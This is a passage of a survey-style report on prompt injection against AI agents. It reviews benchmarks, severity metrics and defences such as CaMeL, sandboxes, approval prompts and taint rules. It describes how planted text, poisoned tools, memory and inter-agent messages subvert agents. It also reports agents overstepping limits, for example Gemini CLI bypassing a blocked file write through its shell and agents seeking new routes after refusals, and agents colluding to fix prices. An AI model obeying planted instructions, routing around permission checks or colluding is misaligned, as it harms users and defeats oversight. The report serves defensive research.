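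The abstract of a later journal version still gives the original headline figures of 85 per cent, 42 techniques and 18 defences.

### What MCPSecBench measured

Yang, Wu and Chen (2025), in *MCPSecBench*, tested 17 types of attack on agents that use the Model Context Protocol. They ran each type 15 times on each of three platforms (Claude Desktop, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the code editor Cursor), except for one type that applied only to Cursor. They report that over 85 per cent of the attacks compromised at least one platform.

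The table of results supports a figure higher than "over 85 per cent". All 17 types (100 per cent) succeeded at least once on at least one platform. The "over 85 per cent" may refer to the 15 types (88 per cent) that succeeded in all 15 runs on at least one platform.

Either way, counting attacks that work on "at least one" platform gives a much higher figure than a typical success rate. If each of the three platforms independently had a 47 per cent chance of being vulnerable to a given type of attack, 85 per cent of types would work on at least one (1 − 0.53³ = 0.85).

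At least five of the 17 are not what most people would call an attack on an agent, because nobody deceives a model: out-of-date connection settings, a known flaw in the client software, two network attacks, and a server left open to everyone on the local network. All five were counted as succeeding every time on every platform. The out-of-date settings don't need an attacker, because they only stop the agent from reaching its server. The data-theft test also had a rate of 100 per cent, but it leaked only the list of the agent's tools.

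Yang and colleagues' test of indirect prompt injection is more relevant here. They put an instruction in a log file and asked the model to process the file. Claude Desktop and GPT-4.1 each followed the instruction in all 15 runs, and Cursor did in 11. The attack failed in Cursor's other four runs because of problems with file paths, not because of any defence. In this small test, Claude Desktop followed the instruction in the file even though it refused every direct request from the user to reveal a credential.

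Fifteen successes in 15 runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least about 82 per cent, but only for that file, that text and those 2025 versions of the products. The user had also asked the model to act on whatever the file contained, and Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests make attacks far more likely to succeed.

### How far safety benchmarks agree

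Conflicting rates would matter less if benchmarks ranked models in much the same order, because a buyer could still pick the safer model. Li, Fung and colleagues tested whether rankings agreed across four benchmarks, using twelve models. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure vulnerability to indirect prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a target.

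They compared the rankings with Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. For m benchmarks and n models, each benchmark ranks the models from 1 to n, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total. Without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

They found W = 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete results and concluded that the benchmarks agree no better than random orderings would.

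This W of 0.10 is a little suspicious, because four unrelated rankings produce a W of 0.25 on average. A value this low could occur if one of the rankings is in reverse order.

The discrepancy probably comes from the AgentDojo column. It lists attack success rates of 100 per cent for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest of any model, and 40 per cent for Grok 4.20, the lowest. Yet the first three models followed none of the 50 injections in InjecAgent. Sakib and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo and found that the attack success rate was 29.4 percentage points higher for poisoned tool descriptions than for tool outputs. The rate for tool outputs in their test therefore can't have been above 70.6 per cent, although a different attack text could explain some of the difference from 100 per cent.

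Li, Fung and colleagues calculated these scores as 1 minus the "security" value. If that value already records successful attacks, the column is reversed. They defend the 100 per cent scores as the behaviour of capable agents that follow every instruction. They also point out that models rank similarly across AgentDojo's settings, but the rankings would be just as similar if the column were reversed.

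The published scores are rounded, but they can show roughly how much this matters. With the usual correction for ties, they give a W of about 0.19 as printed, not 0.10. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to about 0.56, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is roughly 0.01). Much of that agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would then be the worst model on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, InjecAgent scores don't distinguish the remaining ten models, and the other three benchmarks give a W of about 0.48, which is not statistically significant. Until somebody checks the original data, the finding of no agreement is unsafe to rely on.

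Even if the column is right, the study is weak evidence on whether tests of prompt injection agree. Only two of the four benchmarks cover prompt injection, and on one of them, ten of the twelve models tied at zero. A model that refuses a user's criminal request may well follow instructions planted in a web page, so disagreement between AgentHarm and AgentDojo wouldn't show that either was wrong.

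Better evidence that the choice of test can reverse a ranking comes from Sakib and colleagues' comparison of tool outputs and descriptions, and from OpenAI's and Gray Swan's conflicting results for GPT-5.6.

### Why published rates run from under 1 to over 90 per cent

Most of the clash between published rates disappears once the tests are compared on a few points. In each row of this table, one main feature of the test changes:

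| What changes | Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview in INFUSE | 8.4% | 41.9% |
| Attacker's skill | Weaker and stronger versions of Shade against Claude Opus 5 in coding | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Number of attempts | 1 and 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 on a desktop | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Success criterion | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gray Swan's competition, with and without the rule that the user must see no sign of the attack | 8.5% | about 16% |
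| Selection of attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro against all attempts, and against attacks that had already worked on some model | 8.5% | 45% |

Attack success rates span nearly the whole range depending on the attacker's skill alone. Readers who see only a percentage are most likely to overlook this factor, because "attack success rate" sounds like a property of the agent. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of their 37 attack papers use automated searches for effective wording, yet most tests of defences rely on texts written by hand.

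InjecAgent shows how quickly an attack success rate can go out of date. In its original tests, GPT-4 followed the planted text in 24 per cent of cases, or 47 per cent when the wording was reinforced. Li, Fung and colleagues ran the reinforced version on twelve recent models, with 50 cases each. Ten models never followed the planted text, Grok 4.20 followed it once, and Llama 4 Maverick followed it 42 per cent of the time. A survey that lists the 47 per cent figure beside a 2026 result is misleading if it doesn't say that the figure is for GPT-4.

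The zeros may not be due only to better models. InjecAgent's texts have been public since 2024, so developers could have trained against them. Even if none did, a result of zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

A single study can also report two defensible success rates. MINJA, a 2025 test of attacks on agents' memory that Li, Fung and colleagues include in their catalogue, reports that 98.2 per cent of attempts got the false entry into memory and 76.8 per cent achieved the attacker's goal. Quoting only the first rate makes the attacks sound more successful than they were. Both rates matter for cascading failure, because an entry that fails today stays in memory and may work later.

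Selection affects the test cases as well as the attacks. OpenAgentSafety, another benchmark in the catalogue, found unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86 per cent of "safety-vulnerable" tasks, even when the user's request was harmless. These were tasks in which something could go wrong, so the rate across everything people ask agents to do would be far lower.

Li, Fung and colleagues attribute some of the variation to realism. They contrast OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers, with ToolEmu, which has a language model imitate the tools and found failures 23.9 per cent of the time. They infer that simpler environments make agents look safer. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, models and scoring, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked in their simple harness against commercial coding agents, most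 failed, which suggests the opposite. Realistic tools give an agent more ways to do damage, but real products also have defences that research harnesses lack, so greater realism could raise or lower the failure rate.

An attack may also fail only because the agent is not capable enough to carry it out. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, calls this "security by incompetence". Attacks on the agents it tested partly succeeded in up to 86 per cent of cases, but the agents often couldn't finish what the attacker wanted. A success rate that is low for this reason would probably rise as models improve, unless they also get better at resisting planted text.

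For these reasons, an average of published rates is not meaningful. A published rate can inform a decision if its model, permissions, type of attacker and definition of success are close to the reader's, but few will be close on all four.

### Severity scores for software flaws

Success rates don't measure how much harm an attack does. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time and empties a bank account is worse than one that works 90 per cent of the time and adds a line of advertising to a summary. Li, Fung and colleagues found that only 2 of the 40 benchmarks they surveyed, ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench, weight failures by severity. In the others, an unnecessary notification can count as much as a transfer of $10,000 to the wrong account.

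Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard it is to exploit, what access or help the attacker needs, and how much it could harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Scores of 9.0 or higher are critical. The base score does not reflect how many people run the software or whether attackers have exploited the flaw.

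MCPSecBench tests CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote servers. The flaw lets a malicious server run commands on the user's computer, and JFrog, which disclosed it, called it critical. The attack worked in every run of the benchmark because Yang and colleagues deliberately installed a vulnerable version. The harm it can do now depends on how many people still use that version, which neither JFrog's assessment nor the benchmark result measures.

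CVSS works less well for prompt injection than for ordinary bugs. Injection often succeeds without a flaw in any particular program, so there may be no specific vulnerability to score. The consequences also depend on the permissions each owner grants. The same email might cause the same model to misreport a meeting on one computer and delete a company's files on another.

A score for one flaw can also miss the chain it belongs to, as the low severity rating for the unauthorised Cline release shows.

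### Measures proposed for agents

Dehghantanha proposes several measures for agents, calculated from logs of their actions. The proposal defines the measures and plans how to use them, but they would need testing on real systems.

The unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy at least once, so it is the same whether a violation is isolated or starts a cascade. The policy adherence rate is the share of all the agent's actions that comply. Suppose an agent goes through 100 scenarios of 20 actions each and commits one violation in each of five scenarios. Its unsafe action rate is 5 per cent and its policy adherence rate is 99.75 per cent. If each of those violations sets off 14 more in the same scenario, the unsafe action rate is still 5 per cent, but adherence falls to 96.25 per cent.

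Privilege-escalation distance measures how many steps separate an outsider's text from a dangerous action. It requires a graph in which the nodes are parts of the system and the arrows show which parts can influence which. The distance is the length of the shortest path from any untrusted input, u, to any privileged action, π:

PED = min dist(u, π)

A larger distance means more barriers. The Cline attack took four steps, from the bug report to the agent, then to the shared cache, the nightly job and the release.

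That example also shows the measure's main weakness. The developers' list of the agent's tools and rights left out its access to the cache, so a graph drawn from that list would have had no path from the bug report to a release, and the distance between them would have been infinite. The measure is useful for checking routes that somebody has thought of, but it misses the others, so its results would be falsely reassuring.

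By default every step also counts as 1, whether an attack gets past it 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. If each step instead had the weight −log p, where p is the chance that an attack gets past it after passing the earlier ones, the shortest path would be the one most likely to succeed. Four weak barriers would no longer look safer than two strong ones. However, researchers have trouble measuring these probabilities.

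Other proposed metrics come closer to measuring harm. Time-to-contain is the time from the start of an incident until it is stopped. For the unauthorised Cline release, more than seven and a half hours passed before a corrected version came out. Patch half-life is the time until half of the vulnerable installations are fixed, which a CVSS score doesn't show. Cost-exploit susceptibility is the amount of money an attacker can be expected to make the agent spend over a fixed period. It covers computing, storage and data transfer, so the theft of a customer database would add almost nothing to the score if copying it cost a few cents.

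### How few studies measure spread or loss

Li, Fung and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks, none of which has robustness as its main subject. Their robustness category includes errors that build up over a multi-step plan. Nine of the benchmarks cover multi-agent systems and seven cover memory, both of which are routes a cascade could take. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in sandboxes with a restricted set of tools, and none tests how failures cascade between agents in real deployments.

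A few of the 40 measure some form of spread. PsySafe gives one or more agents a harmful personality and records whether the others follow. Under its strongest attack, dangerous behaviour appeared in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, but the agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. BackdoorAgent found that hidden triggers planted in an agent's memory persisted in 78 per cent of cases. The catalogue ends in March 2026 and doesn't include the worm experiments by Zhang and colleagues or *OrchestraBench*, which measure spread more directly.

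Li, Fung and colleagues recommend that future tests follow errors through at least five tool calls and observe each agent for at least ten sessions. *OrchestraBench* meets the first standard in its longer chains, if an arithmetic step counts as a tool call. *Bad Memory* uses three sessions, well below the recommended ten.

Measurements of loss are rarer still. ColludeBench estimates economic damage in a simulated market, where the benefit to consumers fell from 79.3 to zero when agents secretly fixed prices. That loss came from collusion among the agents rather than from text planted by an outsider. Li, Fung and colleagues also point out that nobody has checked benchmark results against records of real incidents, so it is unknown whether agents with worse scores cause more harm.

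A simple formula shows how much this leaves out:

expected loss = E × p × L × (1 + R + R² + …)

Here E is the number of times agents encounter an attack, p is the success rate, L is the average loss for each compromised agent, and R is the average number of further agents that each one compromises. If R is below 1, the sum in brackets equals 1/(1 − R). At R = 0.5, spread doubles the loss, and at R = 0.9 it multiplies the loss by ten. If R is 1 or more, the losses keep growing until the attack has reached every agent it can or somebody stops it.

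The surveys mostly cover research on p, the attack success rate. The web searches give a rough estimate of E for public pages, and incidents like Cline's give scattered values of L. The only figures for R come from a handful of small laboratory set-ups. Doubling p doubles the expected loss, but raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by five, so more precise values of p would do little to narrow an estimate of the harm.

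## Theory and tests of limiting an agent's permissions

Tighter permissions are meant to limit how much damage a compromised agent can do and how many other agents it can compromise. They don't make an agent harder to deceive. The theory is that broad permissions let a deception cause cascading failure. This theory is well developed, but few experiments have tested it directly.

### Agents as operating systems

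Operating systems such as Windows and Linux treat any program as potentially hostile, so they keep programs out of each other's memory and check their access to files. *Ring-0 by Default*, from October 2026, argues that a coding agent now does much of an operating system's work without these protections. The agent shares the computer's files, processes and network connections among several tasks, controls how those tasks reach the machine, and keeps saved state between sessions. The title is a metaphor based on ring 0, the processor mode with full control of the machine, which operating systems reserve for their own core. Whatever the model generates runs with the user's full authority, whether the user or a web page prompted it.

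The paper takes 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looks for each one's counterpart in agents. It finds a close equivalent for 11 and none for 65, most of which are protections. Many of these verdicts (84 of the 116) rest on the paper's own reading of product documentation and design, so some could change on testing. On this view, the main attacks on agents are old ones under new names:

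| Attack on an agent | Older equivalent | Protection that agents lack |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Untrusted input takes control of what a program does next | A boundary between data and whatever chooses the next action |
| Tool poisoning | A malicious device driver | Signed tools, and a check when a tool's description changes |
| Memory poisoning | Tampering with a system's stored data | Integrity checks and a record of where each entry came from |
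| Agent worms | The same takeover, spread through messages between programs | Proof of who sent a message |

The paper judges defences by a test that James Anderson published in 1972 for reference monitors, the components that check every access to a resource. The test requires that nothing can bypass the monitor, that the programs it governs cannot alter it, and that it is simple enough for people to verify. A sandbox enforced by the host computer can meet all three requirements, but a rule in the agent's prompt meets none of them, because the model may ignore it and planted text arrives in the same input.

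Thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model, show that checks outside the model can also fail. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode, but its shell has no such check. With no attacker involved, the agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five runs to finish its task, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

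The tests of sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, bear more directly on cascades. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could, so delegating work passes on the parent's permissions without narrowing them. These experiments test whether a boundary holds and do not provide attack success rates.

### Where the comparison breaks down

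A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. The permissions an agent needs depend on its task, which the user describes in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on one entry in a bug tracker. The agent needs to open that entry and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the entry, the permissions have to change. By then, the context window contains text written by a stranger, which could influence any model that writes the new rules. Clearing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

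Agents also need to act on some outside text, such as a project's setup file. Operating systems and browsers have a similar problem with plugins and scripts, and they confine that code according to its source. But a website's owner chooses which scripts to include, and each script usually has an address that identifies its source. An instruction that an agent finds in the middle of a document has neither safeguard.

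Rules also need actions with a clear meaning. A rule about emailing a particular person is easy to write, but a rule about clicking a particular point on the screen is nearly impossible to write, because the same click could close a window or approve a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a project called ceLLMate that avoids this problem in browsers by applying rules to the web requests that clicks produce. Desktop programs have no equivalent layer. Shell commands are also hard to write rules for, since a short, ordinary-looking command can start a script that does almost anything.

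### CaMeL, which plans before it reads

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) avoids these problems but is somewhat less flexible. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, building on Willison's earlier suggestion to divide an agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's parts and proposes an extension. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to a colleague.

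The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the notes, summarises them and emails the result to the colleague. The agent has not yet read any outside content.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the notes in a variable and never passes the contents to the planner.

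Summarising requires a language model, so the interpreter gives the notes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, this model may well try to follow it, but it can only return text. The program contains one email call, and the notes cannot add another.

Planted text could still corrupt the values the program uses. For example, if the program took the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker could substitute a different one. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and the interpreter tracks which values depend on which. Before every tool call, a policy (a small function written in advance) checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or blocks the call. One policy might block emails that would send private data to anyone who isn't already allowed to read it.

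CaMeL protects against poisoned tool outputs without relying on a model to recognise an attack. But it needs the planner's input to be free of malicious instructions, and the planner reads tool descriptions, so a poisoned description would reach it directly unless somebody had vetted the tool.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results on AgentDojo: CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and kept task performance comparable. Later tests confirm the first part but show a larger cost. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents led by an orchestrator. They ran the same 949 attacked cases on five models, with no protection, with CaMeL on each agent, and with an extended version called multi-CaMeL. They set no policies on data, so the results show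 the effect of fixing the plan in advance. The figures are attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Nearly all of the average improvement comes from the two models at the top. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL had nothing to prevent. GPT-5.5's result is weaker evidence of security than CaMeL's zero successful attacks, because the attack texts were fixed and a better attacker might find wording that works on GPT-5.5. Text that a CaMeL agent's planner never reads cannot add a step to its plan, however it is worded.

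Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional work. Adding CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all agents, and 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, and the researchers had to add a description of every tool's output format to make this workable. Stronger models seem to handle this better, but many users would still not accept a 13-point loss for protection against an attack they may never face.

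### Protected agents that deceive each other

The attacks that still worked against teams of CaMeL agents show how a cascade can pass through individually secure components. In one demonstration, the user asked a team of three agents to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants' details. The first agent read a database that contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator had the data summarised and sent the summary in a message to the third agent, which was responsible for sending messages. The first agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans. But the third agent treated the orchestrator's whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted text and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

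Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. It accounted for every successful attack on the teams in which each agent ran CaMeL. They also prove that if a team has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, there is some request for which that data will determine an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that agents can pass on what their tools return.

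No agent in the demonstration had broad permissions. The leak required one agent that could query a database and another that could send messages. Dividing permissions among specialised agents therefore protects less than it seems to if the agents can instruct one another freely.

Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by splitting each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. Only the instruction reaches the receiving planner, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On AssetOpsBench, this reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL was designed for teams in which one agent gives orders to others and all of them follow the protocol, so it offers little help with messages from another company's agent.

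### CaMeL on a desktop

An agent that operates a desktop normally looks at the screen before each click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write the whole plan, with branches for the situations it expects, before any model views the screen. A quarantined model then describes the screen. Another quarantined step answers a yes-or-no question from the plan, such as whether a login page is showing, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of a plan goes unused in each run.

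Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. This figure comes from 109 tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. Judging by the published totals, these are the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28 per cent, on the first attempt. The unprotected agent was limited to 15 steps, which cut its score on the full benchmark from a published 58.1 per cent to 37.7 per cent.

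The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19 per cent for small open models. This compares the protected version of one small model, which scored 29.0 per cent on the full benchmark with three attempts, with the unprotected version, which scored 24.4 per cent, apparently with a single attempt. On first attempts alone, the protected version scored about 22 per cent, slightly below the unprotected one. That is still respectable for an agent whose planner never sees the screen, though the result is partly due to the planner, which is a separate model.

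The protected agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. A related design called Fides, which calls the planner again at every step, completed a similar share of tasks but used nearly 30 times as many.

This design prevents planted text from adding an action to the plan. An attacker can still mislead the model that views the screen, so that the interpreter takes a branch in the plan that is wrong for the situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, an agent could mistake an advertisement for a routine notice and end up on an attacker's website. Policies don't help much because clicks have no fixed meaning. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had reported. Attacks got past both checks, and stricter settings flagged too many harmless pages.

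How much this matters depends on the plan. A plan that only looks up a train time has few harmful branches. A plan that may transfer money has more, although an attacker would probably have to mislead the agent several times in a row to exploit them.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its task. Relying on the model to apply this principle doesn't work well. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models that had to manage their own use of privileges, with 500 attacked cases for each model and type of agent. Attacks succeeded in 90.55 per cent of cases on average when the agent decided each step as it went, and in 79.05 per cent when it wrote a plan first. The attacks were carefully made, so these rates are not typical. CaMeL's agents also plan first, but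 its interpreter enforces the plan, whereas the agents in this test were free to abandon theirs.

A list of permitted tools isn't enough either, because two permissions that are harmless alone can be harmful together. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed this without any attacker. A user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to copy a configuration file into a new project and later to publish the project. The file contained a private access key, which the agent published with everything else. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a similar problem caused by an attack. The user had allowed an agent to read its conversation history and to send Slack messages, and a planted instruction made it send the history over Slack, which the user had never agreed to.

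A sandbox can block such combinations, for example by cutting off the network. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off such a blunt restriction as soon as it gets in their way. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found in the public OpenClaw configurations they examined, none of which used a sandbox. Adam and colleagues propose smaller sandboxes inside each tool. A program first analyses the tool's code to see whether it writes files or contacts the network. The tool's developer then wraps each of these operations in its own sandbox. The agent's software sends a new policy with every call, so a tool might be allowed to write to the project folder for one task and nowhere for the next.

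This would also help with misleading tool descriptions, because the software would rely on what the code does, not how it is described. So far, Adam and colleagues have tried it on one real tool server, where the analysis correctly checked the sandboxes and found operations that had no sandbox. The approach needs tool developers to cooperate and somebody to supply the policy, which is the hardest part.

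### Approval prompts

Most coding agents instead ask the user before they do something risky. This leaves the decision to the one person who knows what the task was, but people get tired of answering. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because the user had turned off approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some reports fell into both groups.

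*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, as Gemini CLI's did when its file tool rejected a request. Refusing one command may therefore only lead to a second prompt, worded differently.

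Fewer and clearer approval prompts might help. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ties each approval to the exact effect of an action, so that an agent can't get approval for one thing and do another. Agents could still complete all 97 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, which is a modest 15 or so a day for someone who delegates 20 tasks. However, the test used simulated approvers, and the study's results on fatigue depend on assumptions about how quickly people stop paying attention.

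Even an attentive user sometimes approves a harmful request. If a user wrongly approves one harmful request in 20, an attacker who can trigger 14 independent requests has about an even chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51). Limits on repeated requests give the attacker fewer chances but don't make any single decision more reliable.

### Rules on rereading saved text

Approval prompts are also poorly suited to stopping an injection from spreading across sessions, because saving a note looks harmless and loading it again usually requires no approval. In *Ring-0 by Default*, text that an agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the next session's input in all three products. Deleting the file didn't remove every copy, because the text was also in the saved record of the session.

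Zha and Wang propose a rule aimed at this step. In their account, persistent spread needs three events in order: an agent writes text that an outsider influenced to a file, a model later reads that file, and the agent then does something risky. They therefore mark such files as tainted and apply the rule

tainted file + model about to read it + risky actions still allowed → refuse the read

Ordinary software may still inspect a tainted file if it returns only a limited result, such as whether the format is valid.

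Three further measures cover what this rule misses. The software locks the agent's main configuration files so that the agent can't change them while running. New memories have to fit a fixed format, which excludes free-form summaries. After an agent reads something untrusted for the first time, such as a web page, it can no longer take risky actions. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can persist under these rules, provided that the software catches every relevant read and never loses track of a taint.

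They tested the defence on one framework and report that it blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated, without disrupting legitimate work. They don't say how many tasks they tried, and the claim about legitimate work is hard to reconcile with their definition of risky actions, which includes running shell commands, using the network and sending messages. Applied strictly, the rules would stop an agent from emailing a summary of a web page it had read, or from running the tests of a project it had downloaded, until something outside the model cleared the taint. A user could clear it by hand, but that would bring back the approval prompt.

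CaMeL would allow the emailed summary, because the planner chose the recipient before the agent read the page. The strict rule is simpler and needs no plan, but it treats everything an agent does after reading as suspect.

### Experiments that change only the permissions

Very few published experiments vary only the agent's permissions while holding the model and the attack fixed. In the clearest one, Zha and Wang switched off file writing and messaging, and each restriction closed one route of spread, as the theory predicts. But they tested only one framework and reported only yes-or-no results, without the number of runs. The outcome is also close to true by definition, since an agent that can't send messages can't spread an infection by message.

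The worm experiments by Zhang and colleagues on OpenClaw are a harder test of limiting permissions. Blocking the attacker's commands barely reduced the spread, even though command execution is among the broadest permissions an agent can have. The sandbox stopped the spread by keeping changes out of the agent's real instruction file.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also held the models, attacks and tools constant, on a much larger scale. But they varied how untrusted text could reach the planner rather than which tools the agents could use.

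Together, these results suggest that a cascade needs a way either to save text where a later session will load it or to pass text to an agent that will treat it as an instruction. An agent can have either with modest permissions. Broad permissions make it more likely that one of these routes is open, but they mainly determine how much harm each compromised agent can do. If a company removes shell access from its agents but leaves them a shared, writable memory, it reduces the possible damage at each step of a cascade but does little to reduce the number of steps.

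### Training models or limiting what they can do

Training models to resist planted text has practical advantages. It works for any task, needs no policies, and leaves the agent free to act on what it reads. It can also make an agent more useful. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and tested it on AgentDojo's easiest tasks. The attack success rate fell from 4.24 to 0 per cent, while the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 24.85 to 28.18 per cent. The percentages fit a sample of about 330 cases, which is small enough that the true success rate for those attacks could still be nearly 1 per cent. Newer models have improved on a larger scale, as GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero without CaMeL suggests.

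Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training alone will always fall short. They compare it to trying to write software that never misbehaves, an approach that fifty years of computer security have shown to be unreliable. A model that refuses 99 per cent of bad requests still accepts 1 per cent, and attackers will search for those. The success of the better automated attacker in Anthropic's coding tests strongly supports this view. Rewording an attack doesn't weaken a limit enforced by ordinary software.

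But such limits require someone to anticipate every route an attack could take, and Gemini CLI's shell shows how easily a developer can miss one. They also prevent some useful work today, while the attack they guard against may never come. An owner who finds them too restrictive will turn them off and lose their protection.

The usual reply is that developers should do both, and there is some evidence that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. CaMeL leaves the quarantined model exposed to planted text, so a model that resists such text will return fewer corrupted summaries and be harder to steer into the wrong branch. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the few attacks that got past CaMeL on each agent all worked on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models that were easiest to attack without it. This is only suggestive, because it rests on about nine cases. Stronger models also lost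 less work under CaMeL, so strict designs should cause less lost work as models improve.

How well a strict design works depends on the task. For paying an invoice or sending a report, a planner can usually write the steps in advance, so a strict design gives strong protection with tolerable drawbacks. For fixing an unfamiliar program, the next step depends on what the agent finds in the last file it read. A fixed plan suits this work badly, so safety depends more on the model's resistance to injected instructions and on keeping valuable credentials and automatically loaded files out of the agent's reach.
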